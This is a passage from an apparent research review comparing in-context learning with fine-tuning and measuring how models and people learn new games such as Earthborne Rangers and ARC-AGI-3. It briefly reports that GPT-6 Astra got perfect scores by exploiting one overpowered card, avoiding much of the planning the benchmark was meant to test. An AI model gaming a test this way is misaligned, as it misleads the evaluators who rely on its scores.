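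Two smaller experiments in the paper suggest that the extra computation is not the whole explanation. In one, the team trained two-pass models with about 107 million parameters and windows of 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens. Window length doesn't change the total computation, but shorter windows mean more frequent sleep and, because each revised window feeds into the next, a longer chain of steps. Loss on the last thousand tokens was 2.306 with the shortest windows and 2.349 with the longest. That small advantage fits the depth explanation, although shorter windows also make the revised context available sooner.

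The other experiment compared sleep with a more common design, in which the model makes several passes for every token before predicting the next, using about the same training computation for both. The common design did better early in the context, but the models with sleep overtook it as the context grew. How a model uses its computation therefore seems to affect how well it learns from context.

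### Training data as a rival explanation

Whether training produces these mechanisms depends heavily on the data. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of handwritten characters and their labels. Each sequence had eight labelled characters and then one more for the model to label. To test in-context learning, the team randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to characters the model had never seen, so the model could only succeed by using the examples.

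The models learned from context only if their training data included many characters that were each fairly rare and often repeated the same character several times within one sequence, a property called burstiness. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning but made the models worse at remembering the labels they had seen in training. They could do both when a few characters were very common and most were rare. Words in natural language follow roughly the same pattern. They are also bursty, so a name that is rare overall may appear ten times in one article.

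The type of network also mattered. Older recurrent networks, including LSTMs, did not learn from context, even with the same number of parameters and the same training data.

The variety of tasks in the training data has a similar effect. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on regression problems drawn from a fixed set of tasks, each with its own hidden rule, and varied the number of tasks. With few tasks, the models behaved as if no other rules existed, which in Bayesian terms means giving every new rule a prior probability of zero. Given examples of a new rule, they answered with a blend of the old rules that best fitted the examples.

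When trained on enough different tasks, the models learned new rules about as well as the best possible method. For the standard model, the threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Training on more examples of the same tasks made the model worse at learning new ones below that threshold and better above it. The rules in the test weren't in the training set, so the models were doing more than recognising tasks they had already seen.

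Larger models needed at least as much variety as smaller ones. The threshold for a smaller model was only 2,048 to 4,096 tasks, and adding layers or making them wider raised it. Making the standard model wider had no effect on its threshold. The paper doesn't establish why, but a model with more capacity may be able to go on memorising separate tasks for longer before a general method becomes the easier solution. If so, a larger model trained on narrow data could be worse than a smaller one at learning something new.

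In-context learning can also disappear as training continues. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, repeated the character experiment but trained for up to 100 times as many steps. The models could solve every training sequence either by using the examples or by remembering the labels. They first learned to use the examples, then gradually lost that ability and relied on memory, while their training loss kept falling. More layers didn't prevent this, and in-context learning peaked lower in an 18-layer model than in a 12-layer one. Training on more characters slowed the decline, and a penalty on large parameter values appeared to stop it.

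Training a small language model for too long might weaken its ability to learn from examples, and developers often train these models for an unusually long time to make them cheap to use. But the language models described here show little sign of this problem. Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy in the Pythia models kept rising gradually through training. Models probably continue to use context because much of what they need to predict ordinary text, such as the names in a new story, can't be memorised beforehand.

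More recent work has applied varied training outside language. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a 928-million-parameter transformer on 209 control tasks, such as driving a simulated car and managing a building's heating, and tested it on 46 others. With recorded demonstrations in its context, the model reached more than 75% of the demonstrator's performance in four of the ten areas. It also did much better than an earlier system on new robot-arm tasks. The greater variety of tasks may have helped, but the team also changed the training method, so the comparison can't show how much.

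### Is size the cause?

Training data can explain why one family or generation of models learns better from context than another. It can't by itself explain the differences within the GPT-3 family, because Brown and colleagues trained all eight sizes on the same amount of text from the same sources. But the larger versions had more layers and used more computation on each token.

The sleep experiment suggests that parameter count is partly a stand-in for those two factors. A model with almost no extra parameters got much more out of a long context, so adding parameters isn't the only way to improve learning from a prompt. Parameter count may still matter, since a wider model can track more features of its input at once, and Lee and colleagues didn't compare their method with building a larger model with the same compute. Size also tends to raise the starting score, and extra passes did not.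 A small model that makes extra passes might therefore learn quickly from a long prompt but still do worse than a large model on a short one.

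## Does few-shot prompting need fewer examples than fine-tuning?

Few-shot prompting doesn't reliably need fewer examples than fine-tuning when both methods use the same model and labelled data. The belief that it does comes largely from comparing GPT-3 with much smaller models. In fairer tests, each method does better on some tasks. Larger models also tend to need fewer examples for fine-tuning, at least on ordinary language tasks, so that part of the scaling trend isn't unique to prompting.

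### Why the usual comparison misleads

Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3, given examples in its prompt, to a fine-tuned BERT-Large, an older Google model. nostalgebraist pointed out in 2021 that the two did about equally well on most tasks, although GPT-3 was about 500 times larger. BERT-Large usually had more examples, but on some benchmarks it had only a few hundred.

Comparing a prompted GPT-3 with a fine-tuned BERT-Large changes both the model and the method. Suppose GPT-3 scores 70% with 32 examples in its prompt, and BERT-Large needs 256 examples to reach 70% by fine-tuning. GPT-3 needed one-eighth as many examples, but this doesn't show that prompting is more efficient than fine-tuning. If fine-tuning GPT-3 on 20 examples would also have given 70%, prompting is the less efficient method, and the whole advantage comes from the larger model.

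nostalgebraist considered fine-tuning a better measure of what a model can do, because it rewards the right answer directly and the model doesn't have to guess the task from a prompt. Either GPT-3 was far more capable than its few-shot scores suggested, or its extra parameters had added very little. The post first said that no one knew which. A later note corrected this, citing a method called P-tuning that had made GPT-type models competitive with BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE. nostalgebraist knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3.

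A fair comparison has to hold at least five things equal.

| Hold equal | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Base model | One model's greater knowledge looks like an advantage of the method |
| Labelled examples | One method draws on more data than the other |
| Effort spent on prompts | The tester's skill at wording looks like the model's ability |
| Validation data | Examples used to choose prompts and settings go uncounted |
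| Computation | One method does more processing for each example |

Computation is the hardest to equalise, because the two methods use it at different times. With 1,000 examples of 25 tokens each, fine-tuning for 40 passes processes a million tokens. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, so the total is equivalent to reading three million. Prompting reads 25,000 tokens of examples for every question, so it uses less computation than fine-tuning for fewer than 120 questions and more beyond that, unless the system stores the processed examples and reuses them.

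### The value of a prompt in data points

A prompt's wording itself carries information. In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) estimated how many training examples that wording could replace. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 355-million-parameter model, in two ways. In the first, they added a new output layer that chose between unnamed classes, so the model had to learn what each class meant from the examples. In the second, they turned each item into a question with a blank, which the model filled with a word such as "yes" or "no".

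They plotted accuracy against the number of training examples for both methods and measured the average horizontal distance between the curves. If the method with the prompt reaches 80% accuracy with 200 examples and the other needs 500, the prompt is worth 300 examples at that accuracy. They needed 1,892 training runs to get reasonably stable curves.

The prompt was worth about 3,500 examples on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and about 750 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages. On RTE, a smaller test similar to MNLI, it was worth about 280. Its value was negative (−424) on the test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Some of the estimates are very uncertain, such as 288 ± 242 for a test of cause and effect.

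Le Scao and Rush then replaced the answer words with random first names. On MNLI, this reduced the advantage by only about 150 examples, which was within the margin of error. On CB, a task with only 250 training examples, it reduced the advantage by 78 examples out of 90. Meaningful labels therefore matter most when data is scarce, since the model can learn arbitrary ones if it has enough examples.

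These figures are for prompts used during fine-tuning, so they don't directly measure the effect of examples placed in a prompt. But they show that many comparisons are biased toward prompting. If the tester gives the prompted model a worded question and meaningful labels but fine-tunes the other model without them, the prompted model starts with an advantage that could equal hundreds of examples.

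### Hidden validation data

People usually choose a prompt's wording by trying several versions on labelled examples. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argued in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that these validation examples should be counted too. Choosing a 32-example prompt for its accuracy on another 500 examples therefore requires 532 labelled examples.

They tested how well few-shot learning works without that help. Nine models, from 82 million to 175 billion parameters, had to complete facts such as a person's place of birth, with five examples in the prompt. Each kind of fact had about 12 possible prompt wordings, and the team chose among them using only the five examples. One method was cross-validation, which hides each example in turn and checks how well the model predicts it from the other four.

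The chosen prompt wordings scored only slightly better than randomly picked ones, and on average 5 to 7 points lower than the best ones, which earlier work would have found using extra labelled data. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% by chance, and about one time in 20 it chose a wording about 40% worse than the average one. For models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, using 40 examples instead of five to choose the wording did not consistently improve results.

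Validation data can also distort comparisons of model size. A model given the best prompt wording often beat a larger one whose wording had been chosen without extra data. nostalgebraist raised a related worry, asking how well GPT-2 might have performed if people had worked as hard on its prompts as on GPT-3's.

Fine-tuning has the same problem. A system called ADAPET fine-tuned a model far smaller than GPT-3 on 32 examples per task and averaged 77.3 on SuperGLUE, compared with 73.2 for GPT-3. But its developers used validation data to decide when to stop training and to make other choices. When Perez and colleagues made two of these choices using only the 32 examples, the average fell to 73.0 or 73.4, depending on the selection method, which is about the same as GPT-3's score. GPT-3's score may also be too high, because Brown and colleagues used validation data to choose prompts.

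Prompt wording seems to matter less in fine-tuning. Le Scao and Rush found that in nearly every experiment, results varied less between wordings than between repeated runs with the same wording. A comparison that uses a single prompt may therefore understate in-context learning if that prompt happens to be a poor one, while still measuring fine-tuning fairly.

### Examples against parameters

*A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters* (Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) examines how many extra examples make up for a smaller model. The researchers fine-tuned four sizes of Google's T5, from 77 million to 3 billion parameters, on 32 to 2,048 examples from each of 12 datasets, training 7,680 models in all. The validation examples they used to choose training settings counted toward those totals, which avoided the hidden-data problem. With 32 examples, for instance, they trained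 on 24 and kept eight for validation.

More examples and more parameters both helped when the model had to classify a text, pick from a list of options or find the answer in a passage. The 800-million-parameter T5 with four times the data did roughly as well as the version with about four times the parameters. When the model had to answer from memory, only more parameters helped.

The table compares the 800-million-parameter T5 with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had up to 64 examples in its prompt.

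| Model and examples | RTE | BoolQ | SQuAD 2 | DROP | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 32 | 68.2 | 65.0 | 39.4 | 23.8 | 5.1 | 12.0 |
| T5, 128 | 72.9 | 77.0 | 55.3 | 26.5 | 5.8 | 11.5 |
| T5, 512 | 79.1 | 82.5 | 70.5 | 31.2 | 5.6 | 12.1 |
| T5, 2,048 | 86.3 | 85.4 | 78.9 | 37.7 | 6.3 | 10.7 |
| GPT-3, up to 64 | 72.9 | 77.5 | 69.8 | 36.5 | 29.9 | 71.2 |

In the first four columns, the question or passage contains what the model needs to answer, and T5, the small model, catches up to GPT-3 with at most 2,048 examples. In the last two, the model has to recall a fact, and 2,048 examples bring T5 no closer to GPT-3.

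The format seems to cause this difference. When the team removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, extra examples almost stopped helping, even though the questions were the same. The paper's explanation is that a few hundred examples can teach a strategy, such as eliminating unlikely options, but can't supply facts they don't contain. To name the capital of Micronesia without options, a model must have seen the name Palikir somewhere, but with four options it may only need to rule out cities like Rome and Tokyo.

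### The same model with the same examples

Unlike the T5 experiments, *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) tested prompting and fine-tuning on the same models, seven sizes of Meta's OPT from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Both methods used 16 examples, phrased as questions with the answers "yes" and "no". The team repeated each test with ten different sets of examples.

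On new questions from the same datasets, the two methods performed similarly. The team then tested the models on questions designed to reveal whether they relied on a shortcut. "The lawyer saw the judge" doesn't mean that the judge saw the lawyer, but a model that only checks for shared words will predict that it does. Earlier studies had concluded that in-context learning does better on such questions, but most had compared large prompted models with small fine-tuned ones.

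That advantage disappeared when the models were the same size. With RTE examples, fine-tuning scored 12 points higher than prompting at 6.7 billion parameters and 11 points higher at 13 billion, but prompting scored 2 points higher at 30 billion. With MNLI examples, fine-tuning scored 9 points higher at 6.7 billion and 8 points higher at 13 billion, and the two methods tied at 30 billion. The smaller models did badly on these questions with either method.

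Fine-tuning had some advantage in this comparison. Mosbach and colleagues chose the best point in each training run by checking accuracy on a full evaluation set, which has far more than 16 examples, while the prompted models used one fixed wording. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because anyone with that much labelled data would do better to train on it. The results refute the claim that fine-tuning inevitably leads to shortcuts, but they don't show that fine-tuning needs fewer examples than prompting.

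In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) removed another source of unfairness by using invented languages, which none of the 18 models (0.5 to 13 billion parameters) could have seen in pretraining. Each language consisted of strings of symbols, such as digits, built by nested grammatical rules. The models got no instructions, only valid strings, either in the prompt or as training data.

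The test was whether a model gave a valid string a higher probability than an invalid one that differed by a single edit. A score of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1 means perfect separation. This score makes the two methods easier to compare than raw loss does, because loss also depends on the prompt and the model's prior probabilities.

Fine-tuning did better than prompting in most models, and its lead grew with the number of examples. After fine-tuning on 512 examples, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, average scores ranged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 family to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. In a few models, including the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, prompting came close to fine-tuning. When the grammar changed after the examples, the two methods did about equally well, and both worked only on the language most similar to the original.

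Prompting also depended more than fine-tuning on familiar tokens. When the team built the same grammar out of tokens that rarely occur in pretraining text, Qwen2.5's in-context learning got much worse, while fine-tuning was hardly affected. Testers who use rare tokens to make a task new to the model can therefore make prompting look worse than it is.

These results have their own bias towards fine-tuning, because Ghosh and colleagues reported each method at its best setting and fine-tuning had more settings to try. It could stop after any of up to 50 passes through the data, while prompting had only five settings. The comparison also covers only grammar, so the prompted models could make little use of their prior knowledge.

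### Prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples

With a long context window, a prompt can include an entire small training set. Agarwal and colleagues drew attention to this "many-shot" prompting in 2024. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) compared it with fine-tuning in 7-billion-parameter models, mostly on sorting short messages into six to 151 categories.

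Going from 10 examples in the prompt to 1,000 raised the accuracy of a long-context version of Llama 2 by an average of 36.8 points. With relatively few examples, prompting generally beat LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Full fine-tuning eventually did best on most datasets, but only with far more examples than would fit in the prompt. On one dataset with 151 categories, neither kind of fine-tuning ever beat prompting with the same number of examples.

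The fine-tuned models, however, had to use a new output layer. The team initialized it with values associated with the first token of each label, which conveys less than a full label such as "lost or stolen card". Given what Le Scao and Rush found about the value of wording, some of prompting's advantage probably comes from this difference.

The order of the examples also matters less in long prompts. Shuffling them changed fewer than half as many predictions with 1,000 examples as with 10. But grouping the examples by category did more harm as the prompt grew, and with 1,169 examples it lowered accuracy by 25.7 points in one test.

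Bertsch and colleagues also prevented most examples from influencing one another while the model processed them, but let the model use all of them to answer the final question. Performance barely changed. This suggests that a long prompt helps mostly because the model can find relevant examples and copy their labels, not because it combines a thousand examples into a general rule.

Stronger models may need fewer examples before the benefit levels off. On the 151-category task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 stopped improving fairly early, and part of their gain came from learning which labels were allowed. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports average gains of 17 points for both GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on image tasks, but these are the gains at whichever number of examples worked best. Choosing that number after seeing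 the results is another use of hidden validation data.

### How retrieval hides examples

Many systems search a pool of labelled examples for those most similar to each question and put only these in the prompt. This is useful in practice, but the number of examples in the prompt is then a poor measure of sample efficiency, because the system also needs the pool it searches. On a set of banking queries, retrieving one example from a pool of about 10,000 gave an accuracy 51.5 points higher than choosing one at random.

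The same problem affects one of the few comparisons on recent models. In *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026) had models translate English into ten languages rare in pretraining data. They fine-tuned Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 using LoRA and compared it with prompting. The table shows scores for translation into Efik, a Nigerian language, where 100 is a perfect match with the reference translation.

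| Sentences used for fine-tuning | No examples in prompt | 5 | 25 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 25.5 | 28.4 | 29.3 |
| 250 | 24.1 | 26.3 | 28.2 | 29.4 |
| 1,012 | 27.3 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 30.1 |

Prompting with 25 examples scored slightly higher than fine-tuning on all 1,012 sentences (28.4 against 27.3). But the system picked those 25 from the same 1,012 sentences for each new translation, so someone would have had to translate all of them first. Both methods therefore needed the same amount of labelled data. Combining them worked best.

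A separate test on Gemini 2.5 Flash compared retrieved examples with random ones. Averaged over the ten languages, 50 retrieved examples scored 40.3 and 250 random ones scored 40.2. With 1,000 examples, nearly the whole pool, retrieved and random prompts scored 41.8 and 41.7. Retrieval can therefore cut the number of examples in a prompt by a factor of about five, which lowers token costs. But retrieval selects from a pool that has already been translated, so the results for random examples better indicate how many translations someone would have to pay for.

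Results for images and text show that comparing prompting and fine-tuning at a fixed number of examples can also miss a later reversal. *HIFICL* (2026) describes a method that trains a small set of added parameters. It needed about 300 examples to outperform the same model with eight examples in its prompt, so prompting needed far fewer examples to reach that level. But for one of the models, 16 examples in the prompt were only slightly better than eight, and 32 were worse, while the trained method kept improving, apart from small fluctuations, up to the 1,000 examples tested.

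### Generalising from the same information

The choice of method can affect which conclusions a model draws from the same facts, as well as how well it performs tasks like those in the examples. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented information either in its prompt or through fine-tuning.

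In one test, the model received statements about fictional celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", and then had to name the person from the description. It was nearly always right when all the statements were in the prompt, but nearly always wrong after fine-tuning on them, because it chose other names that had followed descriptions in training. In-context learning also did better on syllogisms about nonsense words, such as inferring from "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon" that all troff are yomp.

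The gap between the two methods was smaller when the facts belonged to a connected body of knowledge. The team took real facts about 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced the words with nonsense, so that dogs might become "gruds". Fine-tuning alone then led to some correct reversals, perhaps because the model could also work out the answer from related facts. Neither method did well when the model had learned only one fact about a category and had to infer the rest.

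Fine-tuning improved greatly when the model first wrote out what followed from the training facts and was then trained on both the facts and these inferences. Given "femp are more dangerous than glon", for instance, it could add that glon are less dangerous than femp. In many tests this method matched or beat in-context learning, without any new outside information. The weakness of ordinary fine-tuning was therefore not a lack of data, and extra computation could partly make up for it.

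These experiments used only one model, and the nonsense words may have hurt its performance. In-context learning also had an advantage because the facts were still in the prompt when the model answered, so the two methods weren't tested on quite the same thing. Even so, they received the same facts and ended up able to answer different questions about them, a difference that counting examples alone would have missed.

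Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, propose a common unit for such comparisons. It is the number of bits saved on new questions:

bits saved = log₂(probability of the right answer after learning / probability before).

If learning raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 40%, it saves two bits, whether the examples were in the prompt or the training data. Some of this saving may come from correcting the model's general expectations, such as which answers are allowed, and even an uninformative example can do that. They also prove that when all the examples fit in the prompt, fine-tuning on them can have an average advantage only if the prompted model fails to use them fully. For language, though, they compared prompting with fine-tuning only on GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards.

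### Do larger models need fewer examples for fine-tuning?

If larger models need fewer examples only when prompted, something about in-context learning must improve with size. If they also need fewer when fine-tuned, the cause is probably more general, such as greater knowledge from pretraining.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, trained models with 1 to 16 billion parameters and fine-tuned them for translation and summarising. The loss fitted the equation

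L = A / (X^α × D^β) + E,

where X is the number of parameters, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and E is the loss that neither can remove. A, α and β are fitted numbers. Solving for D gives the examples needed to reach a fixed loss, which are proportional to

X^(−α/β).

If α were 0.2 and β were 0.1, a model twice as large would need a quarter as many examples. The fitted α was clearly larger than β for LoRA and for prompt tuning, which trains a string of numbers placed before the input. For these methods, doubling the model's size would cut the examples needed by more than half. Full fine-tuning had a higher β, so the reduction for it was probably smaller.

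But the equation gives models of all sizes the same β, so each doubling of the data removes the same fraction of the loss above E. A larger model reaches the target with fewer examples because it starts closer to it. The equation fit well overall, but less well for some of the largest models. The fit covers 8,000 to 25 million examples, so it may not hold for a few dozen.

The T5 results also show that size and data can substitute for each other on many tasks, and OPT models fine-tuned on only 16 examples improved with size. The invented languages are the exception, because models of every size became nearly perfect on them with enough fine-tuning, and the largest model was the best in only a few families. A larger model's knowledge of German or of news articles doesn't help it with an unfamiliar grammar. We would expect this pattern if much of the reduction in fine-tuning examples comes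 from larger models covering more tasks.

The largest Qwen, Pythia and Llama 2 models were the best in their families at learning the invented languages in context, but the 7-billion-parameter Mistral beat the 12-billion one. Larger models may therefore have an advantage that is specific to prompting. But on natural language, a large model's need for few examples in its prompt isn't by itself evidence of such an advantage, because the model would probably also need fewer examples than a smaller one for fine-tuning.

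### A protocol for a fair test

No single study has held everything equal, but their methods can be combined into a better test:

1. Train or choose several sizes of one model family with the same pretraining data and the same post-training. Use each model for both methods.
2. Include an invented task written in familiar tokens and a natural task with invented facts. Check that every model starts at chance.
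3. Set a total budget of labelled examples, such as 8, 32, 128, 512 and 2,048. Anything used for training, retrieval, validation or choosing a prompt comes out of that budget.
4. Give both methods the same instructions and label words. Decide in advance how many wordings and training settings to try, and allow the same number for every model size.
5. Repeat each test with at least ten sets of examples and several orders. Report the spread as well as the average.
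6. Score answers by both accuracy and bits saved, on questions like the examples and on questions that require a reversal, a new combination or a changed distribution.
7. Record the computation used for learning and for answering. Run a second comparison in which fine-tuning and prompting have the same total for a stated number of questions.
8. Keep the final test questions hidden until every choice is fixed, and use them once.

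The main result would be the number of labelled examples each method needs to reach the same score at each model size. Suppose a small model needs 400 examples for prompting and 200 for fine-tuning. If a large model needs 100 and 50, both numbers have fallen by a factor of four, so prompting has benefited no more from size than fine-tuning has. If the large model instead needs 50 for prompting and still needs 200 for fine-tuning, only in-context learning has improved.

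## How do models compare with people when both learn something new?

By late 2026 the strongest models matched or beat people on some tests of learning something new, though models had scored far below people on the same tests that spring and summer. Their learning on those tests is human-level, meaning that they reach similar scores with a similar amount of practice. To be human-like, it would also have to show similar errors, similarly shaped learning curves and similar trouble when the task changes, and few studies have checked for these. The results are also weak evidence about the effect of model size, because some of the biggest gains came from giving the same model a better memory or better tools.

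### Ten games of Earthborne Rangers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tests learning with a board game called Earthborne Rangers, in which players explore a wilderness using a deck of cards. The test covers a part of the game with 21 possible objectives. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. Epoch picked the game because few people know it, so models are unlikely to have memorised good play, and because it needs very little spatial reasoning.

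In the test, called EBR-bench, a model plays the same part of the game repeatedly. It has the rulebook, a card lookup tool and a map. Its parameters don't change between games, so it can carry lessons forward only in its context and in notes it writes to files. When the context gets too long, a summary replaces the older text, a step called compaction. The model is still learning in context, but it writes much of that context itself.

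In July, the launch report, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), found almost no learning. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same throughout 30 playthroughs, far below the 20 objectives one expert had reached. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored models from a year earlier only because they started higher.

The models also kept making the same mistakes. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round this way, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. As a result, they got about eight rounds a day, while an expert gets 15. They also experimented little with their decks, even though the best possible score with a strong deck may be twice that with a weak one. There are 32 basic types of deck, and each model used one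 type for at least half of its practice games.

Poor note-taking was only part of the problem. When Epoch gave the models an experienced player's advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

Models have since begun to improve with practice. Epoch AI's methods page for the benchmark, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, reports that by October, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, while other leading models completed two or three more. According to a later Epoch data insight, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs, and they improved almost as much as people did.

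### How Epoch measured the people

The human figures come from a small and unusual group. Epoch recruited 15 people through the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators. Two dropped out, leaving results from 13. They played between mid-July and mid-August 2026, through a text interface and with nearly the same information as the models. Epoch paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus bonuses for high scores. They had ten playthroughs, and the last two counted, but they could finish early if they declared in advance which two would count.

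Epoch had to calculate the gain from practice differently for people and models:

- model's gain = best of the last two games in a ten-game run − best score in a separate two-game run
- person's gain = best of the last two games − best of the first two games

Unlike a person, a model can start again with no memory of earlier games. In the two-game run, the model had to score well immediately, whereas people knew that their first two games didn't count. If some people experimented in those games, their starting scores were too low and their gains look too large. Epoch read the records and found nobody who treated the early games as unimportant.

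Prior experience could bias the comparison the other way, because some participants had already played Earthborne Rangers and had less left to learn. "Almost as much as humans" is therefore a rough comparison with 13 people of mixed experience.

Epoch reported in an October update that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which let it avoid much of the planning the test was meant to measure. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch removed it from the game in September, after the human study had finished, so the human reference scores come from a slightly easier game than the one newer models play.

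The card also shows why two numbers summarize learning poorly. Over ten games, a player who gets a little better at everything can improve as much as one who makes no progress until discovering one trick. The first player would probably cope better if the card were taken away.

Size can't explain all the differences between the models' scores, because memory settings alone can change a score substantially. Starting compaction at 250,000 tokens, instead of near the limit of the context window, raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives. The same change lowered Claude Fable 5's score by 11.9 points. Generality Labs, which Epoch hired to audit the test, found that models often left contradictions in their notes and wrote down anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. It suggested making them reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch declined because it considers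 keeping useful notes part of the ability it wants to measure. That's a reasonable choice, but it means a low score could come from bad notes, a failure to use good ones, or both.

### Gains that last and gains that fade

Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 32 students with four self-improving agents, AI systems designed to revise their own methods after each attempt. The students played 709 games in total, about 22 each. The students' play changed in lasting ways, while the agents' gains were brief.

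How long a gain lasts can matter as much as its size. Suppose one player scores 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 over five games, and another scores 5, 5, 9, 5 and 6. Both have a best score of 9, but only the first has clearly learned to play at that level. The second may have been lucky, or found a good idea and then lost it. The best score alone hides this difference, so a comparison with people should include the whole learning curve. Like Epoch's test, the study counted attempts rather than examples. It also compared four agents of different designs, so it can't isolate the effect of model size.

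Lee and colleagues, who tested the models that make extra passes through their layers, also say that people still learn substantially more from limited experience than language models that learn from context. They cite a 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues for this, and their own experiments compared models only with other models. The claim is hard to apply to every task, because on one widely watched test the gap between people and models closed within months.

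### Puzzle games without instructions

That test is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), bases the score on the number of actions a player needs, so the test is a fairly direct attempt to measure the efficiency Chollet wrote about in 2019.

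The designers tried to make the games new to both people and models. They used no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and avoided conventions such as green for "go". They also rejected games that were too similar to each other. Two games probably had too much in common if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The 110 private games, which determine official scores, are harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different from them.

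*VISTA* (2026) reports that the human study had 486 participants from the general public, not selected for any special skill. Ten people tried each game, all for the first time, with a soft limit of 20 minutes and a hard limit of 30. The organisers kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level.

The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. Some games were too hard for most of the people who tried them. The human baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it, so it excludes everyone who got stuck. For a hard final level, it could be based on only two people. This baseline is harder to match than an average person's performance, but easier than an expert's.

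If a person needs h actions for a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

(h / a)²,

with a limit on the credit for beating the human figure. If people need 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Levels that the model doesn't finish score zero, and later levels count for more. A model that completed every level with three times as many actions as people would score only about 11%. Low scores on this test can therefore hide a fair amount of ability, and a rise from 11% to 100% can mean that a model now needs a third as many actions.

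When the test launched in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% in its best set-up. In one run, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The organisers found that once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. They had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could finish the games.

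The table also includes later results, which Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the other set-up, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction.

| Model | Standard set-up | With retained reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
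| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

It isn't obvious which column is fairer to compare with people. The standard set-up treats all models alike, but it makes them discard the reasoning behind each move and rely on short notes, which people don't have to do. Letting models keep their reasoning is closer to how people played, and the best models have passed the human baseline under that condition.

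### What the number of actions leaves out

The score adds together the actions a player uses to find out how a game works and those used to carry out a plan, so it doesn't directly measure how many examples the player needed to learn. Suppose a person explores for 15 actions and then takes a clumsy route of 35 actions to the goal, while a model explores for 25 actions and then takes the shortest route, which is 20. The model gets the better score, with 45 actions to the person's 50, although it needed more experience to understand the game.

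Some systems have this kind of advantage in planning. An agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) cleared 143 of the 183 levels in the public games, and on those levels it typically used 77% as many actions as the human baseline. Once it understood a level, it wrote a search program in Python and followed the route the program found. The people in the human study had no such tool, or even a scratch pad. A test could measure learning alone by counting only the actions a player takes before it can correctly predict what each move will do.

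The score also leaves out any reasoning between moves. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% at a cost of $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. A learner that can think for as long as it likes about each observation should need fewer observations, so a model may use experience efficiently while wasting computation.

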